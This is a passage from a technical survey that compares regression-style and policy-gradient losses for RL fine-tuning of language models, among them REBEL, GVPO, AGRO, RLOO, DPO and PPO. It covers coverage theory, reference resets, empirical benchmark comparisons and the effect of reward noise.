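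which is REBEL's loss on every pair, or GVPO's loss times 2k/(k − 1). Its gradient is

−2 beta sum over i of ( R_i − mean of the other R_j ) grad log pi(y_i|x).

The term in brackets is RLOO's weight, which is four thirds of GVPO's for a group of four responses. Sun and colleagues reach the same result in their own framework, where the squared distance with leave-one-out baselines becomes RLOO when the responses are sampled from the current policy. An RLOO run with a reward that includes a KL penalty is therefore already performing regression, although its developers may describe it as maximising reward.

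Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes training a 111-billion-parameter model with Contrastive Policy Gradient. Cohere used the method wherever there was a reward to optimise, whether from a reward model or an automatic checker, and mostly trained either on stored responses or strictly on-policy. The same loss is RLOO on fresh responses and an off-policy regression on stored ones.

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, derive nearly the same method, AGRO, from the fact that r − s is equal for all responses at the optimum. They also work out what happens if the sampling distribution is not held fixed. Since the policy generates the responses, changing its parameters changes which responses the variance averages over. Let w be the centred KL-shaped reward. The extra term in the gradient is

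(1/2) E_pi[ w² grad log pi(y|x) ].

Descending along this term lowers the probability of responses with a large w², whether w is positive or negative. In the example, the full step at the reference moves the parameters of A, B and C by −0.32, 0.17 and 0.15, so B gains slightly more than C even though B has the lower reward. The term does not change the optimum, because w is zero for every response there.

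Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics problems, with four responses per problem and beta at 0.001. The penalised policy gradient and AGRO without the extra term performed alike, as expected from the identity, each raising test accuracy by about 4%. AGRO with the extra term raised it by about 7%. The similar results for the first two are a useful check on the algebra, but with only two runs of each version, the larger gain is weak evidence that the extra term helps.

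Several common practices make the two gradients differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and uses a different penalty gradient. Taking several updates on one batch also makes the gradients differ, because after the first update the responses no longer come from the current policy.

In methods such as REBEL and GVPO, each round begins at its own reference, where the penalty has no effect. If the responses are fresh, the first step of a round is therefore plain REINFORCE with a baseline, and the penalty enters at the second step on the same reference. A run that replaced its reference after every step would maximise reward without a penalty, whatever the value of beta.

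### When the samples are old

Suppose beta is 1 and training has overshot, so that A, B and C now have probabilities of 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. The stored responses come from the reference policy. The table compares how the true policy gradient and the squared loss on the stored responses push each parameter.

| Response | Current probability | Policy gradient | Squared loss on reference samples |
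|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.163 | 0.124 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.801 | −0.189 | −0.26 |

Both gradients correct the overshoot, but they differ on B. The policy gradient weights each response by its current probability, while the squared loss weights it by how often the sampler produces it. The gradients still coincide at the optimum, where each response contributes zero to both.

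Following the policy gradient with stored responses requires importance weights, the probability ratios that Zhang and colleagues designed GVPO to avoid. For a whole response, the weight pi(y|x)/mu(y|x) is a product over tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few responses then dominate the gradient estimate. Clipping the weights limits this but biases the gradient.

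Leaving the weights out can be worse. In a small tabular problem, Tang and colleagues combined a reward term estimated from reference samples with the exact gradient of the KL penalty. The policy did not converge to the optimum, whereas AGRO did. In the three-response example, the unweighted reward term pushes A's parameter down by 0.35 at every step, however rare A has become. The penalty's push on that parameter is proportional to A's current probability, so it shrinks as A becomes rarer. With beta at 1, training drives A to zero and leaves B at about 52% and C at about 48%, far from the optimum of 18% for A, 29% for B and 53% for C.

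The squared loss avoids this because its reward and penalty terms use the same samples with the same weights. Once A's implicit reward falls too far, its residual changes sign and training raises that implicit reward again. As with GVPO, the sampler must be able to produce every response and the model must be able to represent the optimum. The sampler also affects learning speed, since a response it produces once in a million samples has almost no influence on the gradient.

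Tang and colleagues tested the extreme case, a fixed set of responses from the reference policy, with beta at 0.01. AGRO reached a higher peak accuracy than the penalised policy gradient and stayed ahead after the same number of passes. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the penalty from the policy gradient. In a milder test, where responses from earlier in the run replaced about half of the fresh ones, the two methods did not differ significantly. The advantage of regression seems to grow with the age of the data, although Tang and colleagues warn that AGRO can also become unstable when the data are very old.

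### How the best response can disappear

On fresh samples, where the families agree, they can also share a failure. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study it through coverage, which they measure as the average over prompts of

1 / pi( best responses | x ).

This is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower is better. In the example it is 5 for the reference policy and 1.9 at the optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that it can rise exponentially even when the expected reward rises.

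The proof constructs a problem with one prompt. Let epsilon ≤ 1/64 be the largest acceptable shortfall from the maximum reward.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3 epsilon | 1/3 |
| About 1/epsilon failures | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The policy is a tabular softmax, training uses exact gradients with a fixed learning rate alpha of at most 1/5, and the KL penalty towards the reference can have any strength, including zero. Suppose the policy is within epsilon of the maximum reward from step T onwards. The theorem then guarantees an earlier step at which the coverage measure lies between

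(1/7) exp( 1/(4 √epsilon) ) and 3 exp( 1/(4 √epsilon) ),

although it started at 6, and it requires

T ≥ exp( 1/(4 √epsilon) ) / ( 630 alpha √epsilon ).

Expected reward rises at every step until coverage reaches this low point. With epsilon at 0.0001 and alpha at 0.2, the probability of the best response falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps. A sample of 50 responses from the untrained reference would include the best one about 99.99% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the lower bound on T is even larger, at (2/(315 alpha)) exp(1/(16 epsilon)).

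This happens because the gradient of a softmax policy with respect to each response's parameter is the response's probability times its advantage over the mean reward. At the start the mean is about 0.5, so the best response and the runner-up both have an advantage of about 0.5. But the runner-up is twice as likely, so its parameter rises twice as fast. Each failure is so rare that its own parameter hardly moves, and the failures lose probability mainly because the runner-up gains it. The best response loses probability to the runner-up in the same way. Expected reward still rises, because replacing a failure with the runner-up gains almost a full point, while replacing the best response loses only 3 epsilon. When the failures are nearly gone, the best response has an advantage of at most about 3 epsilon, multiplied by a tiny probability, so the gradient almost vanishes.

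A strong penalty for departing from the reference would limit this loss, but it would also keep the final policy too close to the reference. Huang and colleagues show that beta can be at most 3 epsilon/log 4, or about 2.2 epsilon, for the policy to stay within epsilon of the maximum. A penalty this weak has little effect until the best response is already exponentially rare.

The theorem is narrower in practice than the step counts suggest. With epsilon at 0.0001, the runner-up's reward is 0.9997, so a policy stuck on it loses only 0.0003 in expected reward. With epsilon at 1/64, the guaranteed loss of coverage is trivial, and the lower bound on T is less than one step when alpha is 0.2. The construction also needs at least three levels of reward. If rewards are only 0 or 1, a tabular policy trained with exact gradients and no penalty raises the parameter of every correct response and lowers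 that of every wrong one, so its coverage can only improve. Networks that share parameters across responses could still lose coverage in ways the theorem does not address.

Huang and colleagues also ran a modified problem with a much larger gap, in which the runner-up's reward was 0.8. REINFORCE with a weak penalty took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. When they used a strong penalty and reset the reference to the current policy every 100 steps, this fell to 2,911 steps. Resetting it every 10 steps reduced the number to 520.

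The squared loss does not prevent the policy from losing coverage if training keeps the original reference and uses fresh samples. By the identity, the loss's exact gradient is then REINFORCE's multiplied by −beta, so with a suitable learning rate the policy follows the same path as under REINFORCE. Huang and colleagues give a related warning about a squared-loss version of online DPO that draws new pairs from the current policy but measures implicit rewards relative to the starting model.

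When regression uses samples from the fixed reference, its push on the best response depends on how often the reference produces that response, one time in six here, and not on the response's current probability. The best response may still become rare for a while, but the gradient that restores it does not vanish. This is a benefit of off-policy regression in the tabular problem, although a finite sample from a language model may not contain the best response.

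### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues analyse the remedy used in the modified run, which applies a strong penalty but moves the reference to the latest policy at regular intervals. Like REBEL and GVPO, their general scheme, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, trains in each round towards the KL-regularised optimum for the latest reference, but it allows any suitable training method.

If training reached its exact target in every round, coverage would improve each time, and the shortfall after T rounds would be at most beta log(C)/T, where C is the coverage measure of the starting model. In the example with beta at 1, the coverage measure falls from 5 to 1.89, then 1.25, then 1.08 over three rounds. After the third round, the shortfall is 0.08, and the bound is 0.54.

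Real training only approximates each target, and the errors could accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that the same rate survives, with log(2C) in place of log(C), if each round ends within a KL divergence of

1 / ( 64 C T² log(eT) )

from its target, where e is the base of natural logarithms. For most prompts, the probability of a best response then never falls below half its starting value. With 100 rounds, "most" means at least 79%. The tolerance is demanding: for C = 6 and 100 rounds, it is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. This condition is sufficient, not necessary, so training may succeed with much larger errors, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

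A strong penalty makes each round easier to solve. When beta is as large as the bound on the rewards, the target changes no probability by more than a constant factor. During the round, each response's probability under the current policy also stays within a factor of e⁴, about 55, of its target probability, so the best response cannot become exponentially rare. With a fixed reference, the same penalty would stop training well short of the maximum.

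The argument does not depend on the loss used within each round. The table gives the guarantees for four methods. It shows only how their resource requirements grow as the permitted shortfall epsilon shrinks, and it omits logarithmic factors.

| Method, with reference resets | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | 1/epsilon³ | 1/epsilon³ |
| On-policy REBEL | 1/epsilon³ | 1/epsilon³ |
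| Kimi loss with the mean reward as its constant | 1/epsilon^3.5 | 1/epsilon^3.5 |
| Kimi loss with an estimate of beta log Z | 1/epsilon³ | 1/epsilon⁴ |

The upper bound for a policy gradient with importance weights and a KL penalty depends on epsilon in the same way as the bound for on-policy REBEL. The bounds also grow with the starting model's coverage measure, in direct proportion for PPO without clipping and for REBEL. Because they are upper bounds from one set of proofs, small differences between them do not show which method is faster in practice.

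Huang and colleagues also analyse a clipped version of PPO with resets, which also stands in for GRPO variants. Clipping limits how many extra samples large importance weights require, even for policies that can change in complicated ways. Their thresholds allow the ratio for a whole response to range from e⁻² to e², about 0.14 to 7.4. The proof still relies on the KL penalty, and whether clipping alone preserves coverage is an open question.

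### The Kimi loss and convexity

The Kimi loss is a pointwise regression that uses the mean reward as its constant:

L = E_ref[ ( s − ( r − mean r ) )² ],

with the latest policy as the reference and source of the samples. As the previous section showed, the mean reward is lower than beta log Z, which makes the minimiser too conservative. Huang and colleagues describe this bias by splitting the loss into two parts,

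L = Var_ref( s − r ) + beta² KL( pi_ref || pi )².

The first part is the groupwise regression loss, which has the right optimum. The second pulls the policy back towards the reference. A stronger penalty reduces the bias because it brings the mean reward closer to the right constant, beta log Z. In the example, the mean is too low by 0.327 when beta is 1 and by 0.063 when beta is 5. Huang and colleagues therefore set beta in proportion to 1/√epsilon for this loss. This requires more rounds, hence the extra half power of epsilon in the table. Estimating beta log Z from a group of responses avoids the stronger penalty but needs a group size that grows as 1/epsilon.

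The guarantees for gradient steps assume a softmax-linear policy, in which each response has a fixed list of features and a score that is a weighted sum of them. The response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, and training changes only the weights. The guarantees also assume that the reward is an exact weighted sum of the same features. This resembles training only the last layer of a network whose earlier layers already contain everything the reward depends on.

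Under this assumption, the difference between two log-probabilities is linear in the weights, because the normalising term is the same for both responses and cancels. REBEL's loss is the square of a linear function, so it is convex and every local minimum is global. The variance in the Kimi loss is convex for the same reason. The other part of the Kimi loss is also convex, because KL(pi_ref || pi) is convex in the weights and never negative, and squaring such a function keeps it convex. With an estimate of beta log Z as the constant, the loss is convex only locally. The penalised expected reward is not concave in the weights, but Huang and colleagues prove a weaker, local form of concavity that is enough for their PPO result.

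Convexity therefore simplifies the optimisation in each round, and it also helps limit the number of samples REBEL needs. Because REBEL's target fits every sampled pair exactly, that number grows only logarithmically with the number of features, whereas it grows linearly for PPO without clipping and for the Kimi loss with a mean baseline. This advantage depends on exact rewards, because no policy of this kind could fit every pair exactly if the rewards contained random errors.

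But a convex loss can still be nearly flat, because its curvature in the direction of a response depends on how often the sampler produces that response. If the best response has become exponentially rare in the samples, it barely affects the squared loss. Resetting the reference under a strong penalty keeps that response common enough to learn from, for both policy gradients and regression. The result therefore comes from the moving reference, not from the squared loss alone. OAPL fits this scheme, but A*-PO does not, because its reference is fixed.

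Some developers were already resetting the reference for practical reasons. Huang and colleagues report that ProRL, a 2025 training recipe, resets it periodically because its developers found that the penalty towards a fixed one could dominate the loss and slow progress. The training procedures for DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 also reset the reference.

The theory is not backed by experiments on language models. It treats each response as a single unit and assumes fixed features, whereas a real network's features change during training. It also assumes that each round comes very close to its target, but Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round. With one step on fresh samples after each reset, the penalty has no effect and the method is REINFORCE, which loses coverage in the theorem.

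## Comparisons with trusted rewards

Only experiments can show which loss works better in practice. The fairest ones use rewards that the experimenters accept as correct, either from an automatic checker or from a reward model that is also used for the final evaluation. Even so, many published comparisons change more than the loss. One method may train on numerical scores and the other on preference labels, or one on fresh responses and the other on stored ones. The methods may also differ in their learning rates and in how they update the reference model.

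### A reward model as the true judge

Sun and colleagues, at NVIDIA, controlled for many of these differences. They treated scores from a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true reward, so that training and evaluation had the same goal. They fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 example responses. For each of 120,000 other chat prompts, they sampled several responses from the fine-tuned model and scored them with the reward model. They then paired the highest-scoring response, labelled as preferred, with a random response, labelled as rejected.

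Their win rate uses the judge's scores to compare the trained model with the fine-tuned starting model on 1,024 unseen prompts. They also tried MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, but its scores fluctuated too much during training to show the progress that was clear from the judge's scores.

In the table below, "soft targets" means RPO with the backward KL, and "squared error" means RPO with the squared distance. For two responses, the squared-error loss is the same one used in REBEL and distilled DPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) learns from single responses marked good or bad.

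| Loss | Responses per prompt | Source of responses | Win rate at 8B (%) | Win rate at 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | Stored | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | Stored | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| KTO | 2 | Stored | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Soft targets | 2 | Stored | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| Squared error | 2 | Stored | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| Soft targets | 4 | Stored | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Squared error | 4 | Stored | 60.1 | 76.1 |
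| Soft targets | 4 | Fresh | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Squared error (RLOO) | 4 | Fresh | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| Soft targets, learned reward | 4 | Fresh | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| Squared error, learned reward | 4 | Fresh | 57.3 | 52.6 |

The 8B figures are averages of three runs, and most have 95% confidence intervals of less than 2 points either way. Each 70B figure comes from one run. With 1,024 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so DPO's 3-point lead over soft targets at 70B may be due to chance. Both methods beat squared error with two responses by too much for the choice of prompts to explain.

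On stored pairs, DPO did at least as well as both regression losses, although it used only which response was better and they used the judge's scores. With two responses, the regression losses differed from each other by about 6 points, even though they used the same information and both have finite targets. In this experiment, the shape of the loss mattered more than whether its target was finite. One likely reason is that squared error emphasises pairs with large reward differences.

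Tuning may also have contributed. Sun and colleagues searched ratios of beta to the reward scale eta from 0.00001 to 0.01 for soft targets but only from 0.003 to 0.1 for squared error, so they never tested squared error with the weakest penalties. But even at 0.003, a reward difference of 0.1 gives a target of 33 for the difference in log-ratios. The model was unlikely to reach that target in one pass over the data, so the narrower search is probably not the whole explanation.

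### What fresh samples and new references add

With four responses per prompt, switching from stored to fresh responses raised the win rate for soft targets by 8.4 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B. For squared error, the gains were 17.8 points at 8B and 2.4 at 70B. Three of these four gains were larger than any difference between DPO and soft targets.

Minimising squared error on fresh samples is equivalent to RLOO, a standard method of maximising reward, so the online runs also compare that method with soft-target regression. Soft targets led by 7.2 points at 70B but by only 0.7 at 8B. On a second set of prompts, from AlpacaEval, they led by 9.4 points at 70B and 3.1 at 8B. At 70B, the policy trained on soft targets also gained reward faster and moved away from the reference more slowly, both of which improve the penalised objective.

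The large gap at 70B may be due more to training instability than to the quality of the two optima. Several of the 70B squared-error runs crashed, but none of the soft-target runs did. Sun and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the online runs at 8B, where the gap was small, but used a single rate at 70B. Those runs also covered at most 13% of the prompts.

The gradients may explain why soft targets were more stable. Squared error puts no limit on each response's weight in the gradient. With soft targets, the weight is the difference between two softmax probabilities, one computed from the explicit rewards and one from the implicit rewards, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Sun and colleagues compare this effect to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

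All of these online runs had access to the judge. When the judges are people, developers must first learn a reward model from the preference pairs, and Sun and colleagues repeated the online runs with such a model. At 8B both losses ended at 57.3%, and at 70B they ended at 52.9% and 52.6%, barely better than the starting model. The learned reward kept rising during training while the judge's reward fell. DPO, trained directly on the stored pairs, had reached 70.5% at 8B and 81.7% at 70B.

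Using learned rewards therefore reduced performance by far more than the choice of loss could recover. The lower figures at 70B are not evidence that larger models are affected more, because the 8B reward model was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and the 70B one with a regression loss. Sun and colleagues also call their reward model training naive, so better reward models might have narrowed the gap.

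In a separate experiment, they repeated the training for three rounds, each time using the latest policy as the new reference.

| Method | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored responses, 8B | 68.0 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| Soft targets on stored responses, 70B | 75.9 | 85.2 | 90.3 |
| Soft targets on fresh responses, 70B | 85.7 | 88.3 | 90.1 |

By the third round, training on stored responses had caught up with training on fresh ones for these prompts. The responses were only loosely "stored", since each round began by sampling new ones from the latest policy. The later rounds also added new prompts. The gains therefore combine the effects of a new reference, newer responses and more data, and no run separates these effects. DPO improved in the same way as regression, so the benefit of repeated rounds does not depend on having finite targets.

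### Numerical scores against preference labels

The cleanest way to test whether regression benefits from the scores that DPO discards is to train both methods on the same responses. Gao and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled five responses to each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and kept the best and the worst. For DPO they used only the label of which response scored higher, and for the first round of REBEL they used the same pairs with their reward differences.

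The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 44.9% with DPO and to 48.3% with REBEL. Most of the improvement therefore came from data that both methods shared. Their uncorrected win rates were almost equal (41.6% and 41.8%), as were their scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts (34.0 and 34.5).

Two more rounds of REBEL made little difference on AlpacaEval, where the corrected win rate ended at 49.7%, and lowered the Arena-Hard score to 30.0. In NVIDIA's experiment, by contrast, results improved steadily. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts, which would fit this difference, since NVIDIA used new prompts in its later rounds.

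An outside test of REBEL was less favourable. Matrenok and colleagues gave four methods the same tuning budget and trained 225 models with each. For chat, they used ArmoRM for all labels and scores. They varied the learning rate, beta, the starting model and the way they collected responses, then chose each method's best model on separate validation data. They ran REBEL for a single round with a fixed reference. The chat figures below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last row gives the average share of tests that the model's programs passed on LeetCode problems.

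| Task and starting model | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 8B, Magpie-Air data | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Chat, Llama 8B, UltraFeedback data | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air data | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback data | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Code, Llama 8B | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

REBEL beat DPO in only one row, by 0.1 points. The code result is especially relevant because the reward is the share of tests passed, with no reward model involved. DPO used these scores only to pick the better of two programs, and it still did 4 points better than REBEL.

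The 7-point AlpacaEval deficit on UltraFeedback with Mistral must instead come from aspects of the responses that affect the judge's ratings but that ArmoRM does not measure. DPO and REBEL both trained on the ArmoRM reward and optimised it about equally well. After correction for length, their scores on it never differed by more than 0.0015 in any of the chat settings, while their gains over the starting models ranged from 0.012 to 0.039.

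QRPO had the best or joint-best chat result in every setting. Its lead over DPO was clear with Llama, but with Mistral it was 2.3 points on one dataset and zero on the other. It also scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on code. Unlike REBEL, QRPO fits single responses and replaces rewards with their ranks, so the comparison does not show which change helped. Extra sampling is unlikely to explain the chat results, because the main runs estimated the ranks from only one or three reference responses per prompt.

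Scores preserved one kind of information that labels lost. ArmoRM's developers had trained it not to favour long answers. Matrenok and colleagues found that longer responses tended to have higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but this tendency was much weaker under REBEL and QRPO. It was as strong under SimPO as under DPO, even though SimPO produced shorter responses overall. A developer who cares about such biases may therefore have a reason to use scores even when win rates do not improve.

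Zhang and colleagues report a much larger advantage for regression in summarising Reddit posts. They sampled responses from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B model, scored them with a reward model, and trained copies of the model with DPO and GVPO. The same reward model scored DPO's summaries above human-written ones 68.3% of the time and GVPO's 79.5% of the time. Three crowd workers compared the two methods on 100 samples and preferred GVPO's summary 66% of the time. Their judgements are useful evidence independent of the reward model, but GVPO was again trained on scores while DPO had only labels.

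Squared-error regression beat DPO in the two studies that introduced REBEL and GVPO, but mostly tied or lost in the two later studies that proposed other methods. The later researchers also had their own methods to promote, but they had no obvious reason to favour DPO over a squared loss. Matrenok and colleagues gave the methods equal tuning budgets, so their test is the stronger evidence on REBEL's single-round form.

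UNA's results show how much else can change along with the loss. Wang and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated responses. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The score-based version of UNA fits the ratings with a squared error. The binary version uses a cross-entropy loss on labels of 1 for preferred responses and 0 for rejected ones, so it does classification rather than regression. The scores below are for IFEval, the test of following instructions.

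| Starting model | Before training | DPO | KTO | UNA, binary | UNA, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.6 | 23.2 | 23.0 | 35.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.5 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 26.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.3 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 39.6 | 53.5 |

The score-based version led on all four models, and did so on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, too. But its learning rate was 0.00003, six times the 0.000005 that Wang and colleagues used for the other methods. They chose the settings by a search, so the difference may reflect what suited each method. Even so, DPO changed the IFEval scores of three of the four models by about 3 points or less, which suggests its steps were small.

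The binary version used the same learning rate as DPO and labels from the same pairs, and its results were close to DPO's and KTO's. Training on single responses was therefore not enough to produce the large gains. Those gains came from the scores, the squared loss, the higher learning rate or some combination, and these runs cannot separate their effects.

### Regression against PPO

DPO represents reward maximisation poorly because it usually trains on stored responses, whereas PPO and REBEL sample new ones. Gao and colleagues compared PPO and REBEL on the same task of summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models of three sizes, each with a reward model of matching size. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones.

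| Method | 1.4B (%) | 2.8B (%) | 6.9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| RLOO with four responses | | | 77.9 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

The iterative DPO runs separate some of the causes. Like REBEL, they train on fresh responses, but they use the DPO loss instead of the squared loss and turn the reward model's scores into labels. Moving from DPO to iterative DPO, which adds fresh responses and labels from the reward model, gained 4.5 points at 1.4B and 9.4 at 2.8B. Moving from iterative DPO to REBEL, which uses the scores themselves and the squared loss, gained another 7.9 points at 1.4B and 7.1 at 2.8B. Scores were more useful here than in the comparisons on stored data.

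REBEL's lead over PPO was smaller, at 3.4 and 2.8 points. REBEL also moved further from the starting policy, with a KL divergence of 32.6 against 29.3 at 1.4B and 29.0 against 27.2 at 2.8B, so part of the lead may come from this larger divergence. For the 6.9B model, Gao and colleagues copied the PPO and RLOO results from other papers. Differences of half a point or less between separate experiments are not evidence that one loss is better than another.

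REBEL's savings in time and memory are easier to establish. It generated two responses per prompt, where RLOO generated four, and it did not need a critic, as PPO does. In measurements on the 2.8B models, it ran faster and used less memory than both RLOO and PPO.

At 2.8B parameters, DPO scored 2.40 on the reward model, slightly above PPO's 2.37, but its win rate was almost 14 points lower and its KL divergence was more than twice as large. A high score from a learned reward model therefore did not guarantee good summaries.

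Wang and colleagues also compared UNA with PPO using fresh responses and the same 3-billion-parameter reward model. The largest difference on their seven benchmarks was 2.4 points, on IFEval with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where UNA scored 24.8 and PPO 22.4. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, no difference exceeded 0.7 points. On AlpacaEval, the Mistral model scored 10.3 before training, 10.2 after PPO and 10.5 after UNA.

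These runs used a beta of 10 for PPO and 30 for UNA, and the models barely changed, so the two methods would look equivalent even if one were better. Training for 20,000 steps took about 6.5 hours with UNA and 8 hours with PPO on the same number of GPUs.

### Mathematics and code with automatic checkers

GRPO is the usual baseline for tasks with an automatic checker, which removes most of the doubt about the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with GVPO, GRPO and several other policy-gradient methods, sampling five responses per problem. Average accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 35.02% before training to 46.69% with GRPO and 52.02% with GVPO.

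The lead of 5.33 points is less certain than it looks. The policy-gradient methods differed from each other by almost as much, ranging from 44.34% to 49.31%. On the AMC benchmark, GVPO's lead of 7.2 points over GRPO amounts to six problems out of 83. Zhang and colleagues kept all settings the same except for the algorithm and report one best learning rate, 0.000005, so the comparison is fair only if that rate suits every method.

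They also ran both methods ten times with different random seeds on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gives a better estimate of the effect.

| Benchmark | GRPO (%) | GVPO (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.59 | 15.56 | 1.97 |
| AMC | 44.34 | 45.78 | 1.44 |
| MATH500 | 76.30 | 77.36 | 1.06 |
| Minerva | 35.40 | 36.03 | 0.63 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.65 | 39.58 | 0.93 |

GVPO scored higher on all five benchmarks, but by only 1.2 points on average. The standard deviation between runs was about 1 to 2 points, so a single pair of runs could easily have reversed the order on some of them. With ten runs each, the AIME difference is about four standard errors and the Minerva difference is a little over one. The advantage at this size is probably real, but it is much smaller than the headline result.

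The gaps were larger with other models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GVPO averaged 27.7% over the same benchmarks and GRPO averaged 24.4%. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of 104 automatically checked tasks, GVPO led in every category with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by 4 to 26 points. Reasoning Gym's rewards include partial credit, which may have contributed to this lead because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and this can turn a small difference in credit into a large weight.

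That division cannot account for much on the main mathematics test, because Dr. GRPO, which omits it, scored 46.77%, almost exactly the same as GRPO. The remaining differences lie mainly in how the methods reuse samples. Each round consisted of four updates on the same responses. GVPO's penalty has no effect on the first update and restrains the policy over the other three, where GRPO relies on probability ratios and clipping. The comparison therefore largely measures how well the methods learn from slightly old samples, where the gradients of the two families differ.

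Distillation, where the reward comes from a teacher model's probabilities, provides a further check. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on its own responses with two different teachers. GVPO averaged 35.99% and 35.35% on the mathematics benchmarks with the two teachers, compared with 24.75% and 27.80% for a policy gradient. These runs made one update per batch, so the unmodified GVPO loss should have had the same expected gradient as the policy gradient, up to a constant factor.

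However, the winning version of GVPO also divided each response's log-ratio by a power of its length, which stopped responses from becoming ever shorter. GVPO generally did worse with little or no such correction. Its large lead in distillation therefore seems to come from the length correction, which the squared loss made easy to add, rather than from regression itself.

Ritter and colleagues tested a regression method, OAPL, on much older samples, comparing it with a version of GRPO that corrects for old samples with importance weights. OAPL achieved higher accuracy on the 2025 AIME, HMMT and BRUMO competition problems. They averaged the highest accuracy reached in each of three runs per method, which favours a method whose accuracy fluctuates during training and gives little indication of a run's final accuracy.

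A coding model trained with OAPL matched or beat DeepCoder, a public model trained using GRPO and several additional adjustments, on the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The OAPL model needed about a third as many generated responses during training. This is a promising result for efficiency, but the comparison is between two complete training recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Ritter and colleagues measured variety as well as accuracy, using Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model can improve at one attempt by repeating its most reliable solution, but this adds little at 100 attempts. OAPL improved Pass@k for values of k from 1 to 256, and its outputs did not narrow to a few answers. Ritter and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the policy that generates the samples, together with infrequent updates of that policy. Both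 are choices about the reference policy, and a policy gradient method could adopt them too.

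## What noise does to the optimum of each loss

The comparisons so far used rewards that the experimenters trusted, but real scores contain errors. For example, an annotator may misread an answer, a checker may reject a correct fraction because of its format, or a reward model may overrate long replies. How much these errors shift a loss's optimum depends on whether they would average out over repeated scorings of the same response, and on whether the loss is linear in the reward. Results below without a named source are original calculations from the definitions of the losses.

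### Random errors in a score

Suppose the observed reward is r + e, where e is a fresh error with mean zero and variance s² each time someone scores the response. In a squared loss on a pair, the target becomes d + e1 − e2 instead of d. Averaged over independent errors, the loss is

E[ (m − d − e1 + e2)² ] = (m − d)² + 2s².

The added term does not depend on the policy, so the best margin is still d. The optimum is also unchanged for GVPO and for a pointwise loss with the mean reward as its constant, because the reward enters their targets linearly. A policy gradient multiplies the reward by grad log pi, so a zero-mean error also averages out there. With unlimited data, both families keep the optimum they would have with exact rewards.

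However, taking the difference of two scores doubles the noise variance. Comparing a response with the mean of k − 1 others raises the variance from s² to s²(1 + 1/(k − 1)), which is 1.33s² for a group of four and 1.14s² for a group of eight.

Losses that transform the reward first lack this protection. RPO with the backward KL converts each reward difference into a probability with a logistic function, which is nonlinear, so averaging the probabilities over the noise does not give the probability for the average difference. If each score has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best margin for C over A in the three-response example falls from 2 to about 1.49. GRPO divides by a standard deviation that includes the noise. In a large group from the reference policy, the same noise raises that divisor from 0.78 to 1.27, which weakens the reward by 38% relative to any KL penalty.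 Noise moves QRPO's ranks towards the middle. With normally distributed rewards and noise of equal variance, a response two standard deviations above average has a true rank of 0.977 and an average noisy rank of 0.876.

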